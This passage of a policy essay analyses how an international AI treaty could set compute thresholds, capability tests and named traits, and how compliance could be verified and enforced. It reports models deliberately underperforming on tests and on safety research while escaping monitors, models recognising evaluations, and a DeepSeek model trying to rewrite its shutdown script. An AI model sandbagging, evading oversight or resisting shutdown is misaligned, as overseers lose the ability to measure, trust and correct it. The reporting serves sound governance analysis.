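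Most supporters of compute thresholds want to use them as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Training takes large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so computation is easier to measure than the alternatives. The number of weights in a model rises with computation but is harder to monitor, and there is no objective measure of the quality of training data. The campaign group PauseAI would also cover models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4, but it concedes that ability is hard to predict. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a treaty that used it as a benchmark would now cover many ordinary models.

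The treaty also has to define which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ for later training that rewards good answers. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁵, exceeds the EU's threshold, because the Act's preamble includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including to generate artificial training data. If a treaty used the same threshold but counted only pre-training, the model would fall below it. No definition of training covers the computation a model uses while answering, although using more of it often lets a model solve harder problems.

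Drafters sometimes overlook the more basic question of whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as developers spend more. The EU's threshold is of this type, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the purpose is to catch a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed 10²¹ operations, the lowest threshold in any proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. The proposal aimed to halt dangerous development altogether and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

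### How fast the line decays

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶/3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. A developer could then reproduce it while staying below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The threefold rate is probably out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If efficiency is also improving twice as fast, the annual factor is three squared, or nine.

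| Time from now | Operations needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, the computation needed for the ability falls below 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year, which is less time than most treaties take to enter into force. But the ninefold figure is an assumption, because METR measured overall improvement, which includes gains from using more computation. The same caution applies to METR's finding, from OpenAI's records, that the errors OpenAI's base models make in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 study by the British research institute GovAI,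 modelled whether AI could speed up its own development without extra chips or staff. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in the result, accounting for 45% of it.

A treaty should therefore give a body the power to re-estimate the rate and change the threshold quickly, rather than set a fixed timetable for lowering it. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest a review as often as every couple of months. Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. At the threefold rate, a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ within three years to keep covering models with the same ability, and by then it would apply to many small companies and universities.

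### The limits in the draft superintelligence agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what controls a compute threshold needs to stay effective for decades. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring from 10²², and cap further training of existing models at 10²³. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

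These limits are low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers could keep running both but could not train a replacement on the same scale. The drafters set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

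A rough calculation shows how the chip limit and the training limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves half that speed, 16 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore easily train without the required approval, but probably not on a forbidden scale. After three years of threefold annual gains, however, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 3.7 × 10²², which the same cluster could complete in under two months. At the ninefold rate, it would take two days.

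This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods, a step its drafters call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They worry about sudden gains in efficiency as well as steady ones. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years' progress in a single step. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest forbidden research. The drafters are right that if research continues freely, a compute threshold must either fall until it applies to home computers or stop protecting against the ability it was written for. But few governments would accept controls on what mathematicians and programmers may study, and a drafter who leaves those controls out should treat the threshold as temporary.

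### Tests as a trigger

A test of the ability itself doesn't become outdated in this way, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen will trigger the rule however little computation went into it. Gupta and Reddie want governments to base export controls and disclosure duties on "live, adversarial benchmarks", tests that evaluators keep updating as models and methods change. Rules based on these tests would cover small military systems that no compute threshold can catch.

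A treaty that uses a test as a legal trigger has to name the test and specify the task, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the pass mark. The number of attempts matters because a hacker may need only one success. A model that breaks into a secure server in 5% of attempts has a low average score, but if it can make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

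The pass mark also has to correspond to real danger. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Righetti to start from evidence that would persuade a policymaker and work backwards to a practical test. Suppose 100 volunteers without laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that resembles part of weapons work. Fifty of them, chosen at random, have the model's help, and the other 50 have only the internet. If 15 succeed with the model and four without it, the model has raised the success rate from 8% to 30%. A treaty could set its pass mark at an increase of that kind. Such a trial is much better evidence than a biology quiz, but it takes months, and a developer may produce several new versions of its model meanwhile. Regulators would probably have to use quick tests first and reserve trials for models that do well on them.

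### Why a low score proves little

A high score on a capability test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. To bring out an ability, which evaluators call elicitation, they try different instructions, give the model software tools, let it plan before answering, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. Small changes in the instructions alone can change a score substantially. A developer that does not want to find a dangerous ability can therefore get a low score by doing elicitation badly.

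A model may also underperform on purpose. In 2024 the evaluator Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test after telling them in writing that a high score would lead to retraining that removed the skill. Some of them deliberately gave wrong answers. A capability-based law creates the same situation, since a high score leads to restrictions. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against 16% on matching tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The results show that a current model can underperform without its developer noticing at the time, although the tasks did not test for dangerous abilities and the drop was associated with the model's ethical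 doubts about the work.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks how a model chooses to behave, and a model that suspects it is in one may behave better than it otherwise would. Tests of ability are affected less directly, because a model's suspicion that its hacking skills are being tested distorts the result only if the model then decides to underperform.

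Evaluators can train a copy of the model on the tested task, which often brings out an ability the model was hiding, though a capable model might resist the training. They can also compare the model's test scores with its everyday work for the developer. Both checks require access to the weights or to internal records, so the treaty should grant it. Otherwise a regulator would have only the developer's own account.

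Miotti and Wasil would address the remaining doubt by requiring developers to produce "affirmative evidence of safety". But the UK institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A treaty that required proof no test can provide would in effect ban every model above the filter. Some campaigners would welcome that, but drafters who want a ban should state it openly, as Scher and colleagues did.

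### The traits in the American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. The bill relies on a defined term rather than a number or a test. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, quotes the term, "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them.

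The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

If a rule names a trait, developers can't avoid the rule by using less computation, and the public can understand it. But two well-informed people can apply the rule to the same model and reach opposite answers. In August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. A prosecutor could call that a capacity to automate research. Narayanan, writing about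 the same data, argues that handing over tasks differs from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Anthropic's chart still showed zero in the category for full autonomy.

The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the ban would already apply. Reason treats this as a drafting failure, but it could equally be deliberate, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Yet Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs. Both statements are hard to reconcile with a ban on possession, because a hospital that held a copy of a leading open-weight model could be in breach if the model had one listed trait. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that the penalties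 cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

The definition of superintelligence has similar problems. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that preceded the full text, Sanders and Casar apply the term to any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably meet that description. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which no evaluator can safely test.

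An earlier American bill uses named traits in a less risky way. The 2025 Senate bill, as published on congress.wiki, would have the government test advanced systems and report to Congress on behaviours such as self-replication and scheming. A vague term does less harm there because a mistake would make part of a report misleading rather than send someone to prison. The testers can also refine the term as they learn more.

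Narayanan suggests a different target, the closed loop in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, and thinks it is more important and tractable than compute thresholds or superintelligence. Casar has also called for a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, which his existing bill mentions once but doesn't define. A drafter could avoid the term by describing the conduct: "No developer shall let an AI system design, train and select its successor unless a named person has approved each of these steps." An inspector could check compliance from a company's records without measuring what the model can do. But approval may become a formality when the approver can't follow the work.

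### Can anyone remove only the dangerous abilities?

All three triggers assume that a developer can address a dangerous ability without giving up the model. Critics object that a general model's abilities can't be separated. A model that can write a convincing novel can also write a convincing lie, and one that programs well can help with both hacking and AI research. If they are right, a rule can't ban any of these abilities without also banning capable models.

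Filtering training data can partly keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small language models before training began. The models showed no loss of unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and a much larger model might work out more of what it had never read. The method suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. Removing hacking in the same way would also remove a good deal of programming, although the sponsors say in their summary that they expect a federal agency to supervise the removal of such abilities.

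A developer can also leave the ability in place and add safeguards, such as filters on requests. A treaty then has to specify which version of the model evaluators test. If a company keeps the weights and sells only access, evaluators should test the version customers use, with its filters on, and make some allowance for users who get around them. If the company plans to publish the weights, evaluators should test the model without filters, because a downloaded copy doesn't include them. The treaty could therefore allow a company to sell access to a model but prohibit it from publishing the same model's weights.

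### A clause that uses all three

These triggers work better in sequence than alone. Computation can identify a model before training, named traits can tell evaluators what to look for, and the tests can decide which duties apply:

> A developer shall notify the authority before training a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and shall keep the model isolated from outside networks until the authority has tested it for the abilities listed in the annex. If the model reaches the level set for any of those abilities, the developer shall not release it without safeguards that the authority has approved.

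The duty of isolation starts before testing because the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. The annex would also need minimum containment standards that rise with the capability being tested.

A model trained three years from now with less compute could match today's best ones and still fall below the line, which is a reason to copy the Commission's power to designate smaller models. That power works only if someone notices the model, and finding undeclared training runs is a separate problem. A small model built only for biology would also fall below the line. To cover such models, an American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) required reports on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but lowered the line to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A treaty could likewise set a lower line for any field in which specialised data makes a small model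 dangerous.

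## Checking compliance with each kind of rule

An authority that receives notice of a training run must still check whether the notice is accurate and whether anyone else is training in secret. A very large run needs buildings, chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Most uses of a model leave only computer records, which the user or the provider controls. Inspectors could therefore check most development rules more easily than most use-based rules. This advantage shrinks as developers spread training over many sites or do more of the computing after training ends, and nobody has yet built a system that rival states could rely on to check either kind of rule.

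### What an inspector could see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Satellite photography and spying need little or no access, while visits to data centres need the state's permission. Other methods depend on rules for advanced chips, such as a requirement that each chip report its location. The table compares the evidence such methods could produce.

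| Evidence | On a very large training run | On a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | The building, and roughly how many chips it can power | Nothing about what people ask the model |
| Records of chip sales and shipments | How many chips a country should have | At most, its total computing capacity |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the chips and their connections match the declaration | Little, unless inspectors also read the records |
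| Company records | Training code, data and logs, which are trade secrets | Requests and answers, which are private and sometimes classified |
| Traces after an incident | Usually none | The victim's server logs, or a seized computer |
| Staff, whistleblowers and spies | Sites or runs that nobody declared | Often the only evidence of secret government use |

Evidence from outside a data centre gives only a broad picture, because a building that trains a forbidden model looks like one that stores ordinary files. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think such evidence is mainly useful for checking that a state has declared all its sites. For everything else they rely on the state's cooperation, and they build their proposals around chips because physical objects are easier to control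 than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also concentrates on finding the chips. It uses a limit on pre-training computation as a stand-in for danger, because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for inspectors to check safety directly.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar task. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools one by one to see what AI inspectors could borrow. The comparison suits chips better than models, because inspectors can count, seal and film chips much as they do uranium, but can't usefully do the same with copies of a model file.

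An inspector could start checking compliance with use-based rules by testing a foreign company's chatbot as an ordinary customer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that this would miss everything hidden from the public, such as a large disinformation operation or a system that carries out cyber attacks. Drafters will usually care most about those hidden uses.

Investigators can also work backwards from the harm. After a cyber attack, they can examine the victim's servers and try to trace where the commands came from. But attackers can disguise the source so well that states often never learn who attacked them, as Harack and colleagues note. Even a successful trace may not reveal a breach of a rule on AI, because malicious code written by a model can look just like code written by a person.

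The remaining source of evidence is people who know what happened. Harack and colleagues think a state could set up interviews and other checks on staff fairly quickly, but that these are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. They are more valuable for secret uses, where inspectors may have no other evidence.

### A check on a training run

Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁵ operations, and country B wants to check a company in country A. Harack and colleagues propose a method that would let B confirm compliance without seeing the model. It would work roughly as follows:

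1. Experts from both countries inspect the company's data centre and install network devices that both have examined. They make sure that data can't travel by any other route, and sensors watch for tampering.
2. During training, the devices compute a "commitment" for the data, code and weights that pass through them. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but nobody can later pass off a different file as the original, because the string would not match.
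3. Country B receives the commitments and nothing else.
4. The company later sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the two countries have built and guard together. Computers there recalculate the strings to confirm that the files are the originals.
5. Programs that both countries have reviewed check the files against the treaty. They might add up the operations, or repeat part of the training and compare the results.
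6. Only the verdict leaves the neutral data centre.

Repeating part of a run can take little computation. Suppose the run consists of 100,000 segments, and the company has secretly used 1% of them for forbidden work. If the neutral data centre repeats 300 segments chosen at random, it has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one false segment, using only 0.3% of the original computation. But chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the programs must tolerate small differences. A company might try to cheat by keeping its discrepancies small enough to be accepted.

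The method shows only what happened on declared chips, so country B would still need satellites, sales records and informants to check whether country A has another data centre.

Harack and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need the special network devices. Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that let a chip certify which program it ran while keeping the data secret. States could start using these features quickly, but they would have to trust the chips to withstand attacks by intelligence agencies. Adding new features to chips would take much longer, since factories would need several years to produce enough new chips to matter. The network devices might take only several months of concentrated work to design and build, but their cost and difficulty at full scale are still unknown.

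Overall, Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Some work has begun. Amodo describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes part of the work. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Both experiments are useful, but they involve far fewer chips than a frontier training run, and neither includes a neutral data centre.

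### A check on use

In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which model wrote a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They could also support a rule on deployment. Suppose a treaty lets companies offer only models that have passed a test for helping with biological weapons:

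1. After the test, the company calculates a commitment to the model's weights and gives it to the authority. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes about 39 minutes and is good for roughly 16 million requests.
2. The model answers a customer's request in the usual way.
3. The company generates a proof that the committed model produced this answer to this request. For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the proof is a file of about 19 megabytes.
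4. The customer or the authority checks the proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without ever seeing the weights.

If the company had secretly substituted an untested model, it could not produce a valid proof. But generating a proof currently takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU work as generating the answer, so no large provider could prove every answer. At the lower figure, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the company's computing. The company would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the authority had picked. Otherwise it could use the approved model only for those.

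FlashProve needs more work in other respects. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model well behind the current frontier. FlashProve also doesn't guarantee that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the software in use all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

The larger limitation for a treaty is that the proof identifies the model but not the customer's purpose. A terrorist could get a valid proof along with the answer. A government that used a model for secret surveillance would never produce proofs.

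Someone or something has to read the requests to find forbidden uses. The neutral data centre could also be used for this, since Harack and colleagues designed their method for deployment as well as development. A provider would commit to its customers' conversations, and an agreed filter would search them inside the neutral data centre, which would release only the number of suspicious cases. This keeps innocent customers' conversations hidden from foreign officials, but it works only for conversations that pass through a monitored data centre. For AI in weapons and other mobile devices, Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years, partly because armies will not let rivals examine the devices.

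### A million false alarms a week

Any filter also makes mistakes, and monitoring use means checking an enormous number of requests. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Suppose each user sends ten requests a week. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000 would then make about 1.2 million false accusations a week. If developers worldwide carry out 200 very large training runs a year, a much cruder check that wrongly accuses one in ten would make about 20 a year.

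| | Requests to one company | Very large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 12 billion a week | 200 a year |
| False alarm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| False alarms | 1.2 million a week | 20 a year |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged request, the company would need 2,500 people working full time just to clear the false alarms. If weapons makers sent 1,000 of the week's requests and the filter caught 900, only about one flag in 1,300 would be genuine. Inspectors could thoroughly investigate each of the 20 wrongly flagged training runs, but a missed training run could do far more harm than a missed request.

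A company could try to reduce the number by reviewing only users with at least two flags in a week. That would leave about 540 innocent users if false alarms were random. They aren't, because a toxicologist or a novelist writing about a poisoning would set off the filter repeatedly. A careful criminal could also spread requests over several accounts to avoid review.

False alarms matter less when the filter only blocks an answer, since a toxicologist who is wrongly blocked can rephrase the question. They matter much more when a flag becomes evidence that a person or state has broken the law. A treaty should therefore not count flags as breaches. It could instead require providers to run a filter and let the authority test it by sending forbidden requests and counting how many get through. With a few thousand test requests, an inspector could measure a company's compliance without reading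 any customer's messages. The test would cover only the provider's duty, and the police would handle violations by customers.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that they endanger the side under inspection. These requirements often conflict. An agreement is possible only if a state will show inspectors at least as much as they need to see. The "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe later described contains technologies for which this condition is usually not met.

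One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors. According to press reports in 1999, American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

Checking compliance can expose secrets under both kinds of AI rule, but this problem is usually worse for use-based rules. To check a training limit, inspectors need to know how many operations a company used to train its model. They may have to examine the company's code to be sure, and that code could reveal a method that would save a rival months of research. To check a ban on a type of surveillance, inspectors would need to know whom an intelligence service is watching, and the service's work depends on keeping that secret.

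The neutral data centre is meant to limit what inspectors have to see. It also protects the inspectors' secrets, because a developer who knew the test questions in advance could train a model to pass. Each side would still worry that the other had hidden something in the shared software that leaks information. Harack and colleagues also suggest simpler precautions, such as giving inspectors information after a delay, when it is less useful to a rival, and keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. They propose research on military data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors would check before the army moved them to an undisclosed place.

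Harack and colleagues credit new ways to verify missiles with helping to make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. But verification methods for AI are mostly still designs, and the nearest thing to real inspections is a set of voluntary arrangements between companies and outside evaluators.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions.

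EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff members have equipment and workspace from Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. METR had less freedom before. Anthropic could have blocked all of METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it neither blocked the review nor redacted any of it.

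The redactions were much heavier in METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, and list what it could and could not discuss.

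This is an example of Coe and Vaynman's problem. Readers learn METR's conclusion but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic showed the evidence to METR, an American non-profit, but withheld it from the public to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic would presumably be much more reluctant to show it to inspectors chosen partly by China.

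OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve each person, can request redactions of non-public information, and has barred Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report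 to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an interview condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a firm conclusion.

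*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The last objection is the most serious for a treaty, whose inspectors would need authority that companies can't withdraw, as bank supervisors have. Social ties are harder to avoid while few people outside the companies have the necessary skills.

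Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because companies don't yet make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. This counts against a treaty that requires models to be "safe", but much less against one that limits computation, because an assessor can compare the limit with records of the computation used.

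A treaty could copy the better terms from these pilots. Inspectors should be able to publish their conclusions without a veto and disclose every refusal of access. A body that represents all the parties should receive the evidence the public can't see, or at least a verdict on it from people the parties trust. The treaty would also have to make access compulsory.

Drafters can learn less from the pilots about use-based rules. The OpenAI assessors examine models in training, in tests and in the company's internal work, but their job does not include finding out how customers use the models.

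### Where training becomes harder to see

Inspectors can find large training runs partly because developers have concentrated their chips in a few huge buildings. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips, and each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A single site would draw 140 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. If the developer split the run among 100 sites, each would draw 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary companies' data centres. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train this way with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspections must cover small data centres as well as large ones. Satellite images would then be less useful, and inspectors would rely more on network records, because the sites would have to exchange data during training.

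Smaller models cause a similar problem. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model needs fewer chips, and eventually they don't have to be specialised. The most powerful consumer graphics cards are already nearly as capable as AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Leaving these cards out of a treaty would make it much easier to carry out but would let some AI work escape inspection. If the treaty included them, inspectors would have to track equipment that millions of people use for video games, making development about as hard to check as use.

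Limits on training also do not cover the computing a model does while answering. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over two days. A company running thousands of copies of a finished model at once could use that much computing every few days.

The boundary between training and running a model is not clear either. When developers train a model by rewarding good answers, the model has to generate huge numbers of answers, which from outside can look like a service answering customers. Amodo hopes to make it possible to check, among other claims, that a set of chips is only running models and not training them.

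However, very large-scale use is easier to check than ordinary use because it needs the same big data centres as training. A company would need such a data centre to run 100,000 copies of a model to automate its research, for example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats large-scale development and large-scale deployment as one verification problem. Drafters could do the same by basing the duty to admit inspectors on the size of the data centre, regardless of what its owner says the chips are used for.

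## Enforcing use restrictions once model weights are public

Most ways of checking how people use a model depend on a provider, but people can run a model without one if its weights are public. In that case, nobody can close the user's account or read the requests, and the developer can't recall the copy or repair its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when the model has dangerous capabilities.

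National law can still forbid certain uses of a model after its weights are public. Enforcement then depends on licence terms, safeguards trained into the weights, the companies that host the files or rent out chips, and punishment for people who misuse the model.

### Licence terms and the Llama case

A developer that publishes weights attaches a licence, which can prohibit certain uses. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

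Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It called a single outdated Llama model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in its own AI. Meta announced no lawsuit and had no way to take the model back. Within days it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Until then, the ban on military use had probably restrained those contractors more than the Chinese army, because the contractors obey licences.

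Normally only the company that grants a licence can sue over a breach, and it first has to learn of the breach. In this case the researchers had described their work in a published paper, but researchers in a secret programme would not. The company also needs a court with power over the user, and a foreign army can often claim immunity. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer calculates them.

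Many leading open-weight models now have no use restrictions to enforce. Epoch AI, a research group, classes the licences of GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted, though Google's Gemma 4 has a restricted licence. A treaty could require every licence to include the treaty's list of forbidden uses. This would warn honest companies and make it harder for an offender to plead ignorance in court, but it would not stop anyone who ignores licences.

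### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. Unlike a provider's filters, this training stays with the weights when someone downloads them, but it works mainly against users who don't try to remove it. According to AISI, anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Hosting sites also carry versions of popular models that have been altered to remove the refusals, so a user may not need technical skill.

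Losing the provider's filters can also change how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down. The rate was 12% with the provider's filters on and 40% without them, and the second figure is the relevant one for a downloaded copy.

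*Deep Ignorance* found that, in small models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse requests. A treaty could require developers to leave out such material for biology, though not for hacking, before they publish a model's weights.

### Hosts and cloud companies

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model or ask users to identify themselves before downloading it. Neither measure helps much with a popular model, because thousands of people may already have copies and can share them directly. Deletion works better against a rare version, such as one retrained for weapons work, if the site finds it early.

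Cloud companies have more influence because the largest models need hardware that most people rent. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Running the model therefore takes at least seven chips, and in practice a server with eight, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. A treaty could require cloud companies to verify who rents such servers and to keep the records for the police. The companies still could not tell what a customer asks the model without inspecting the customer's private work.

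A rich user could buy the server, since its eight chips are below the limit of 16 in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Smaller models are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models' performance within a year. Supervising cloud companies may therefore control a given capability for only about a year.

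### One attack across four countries

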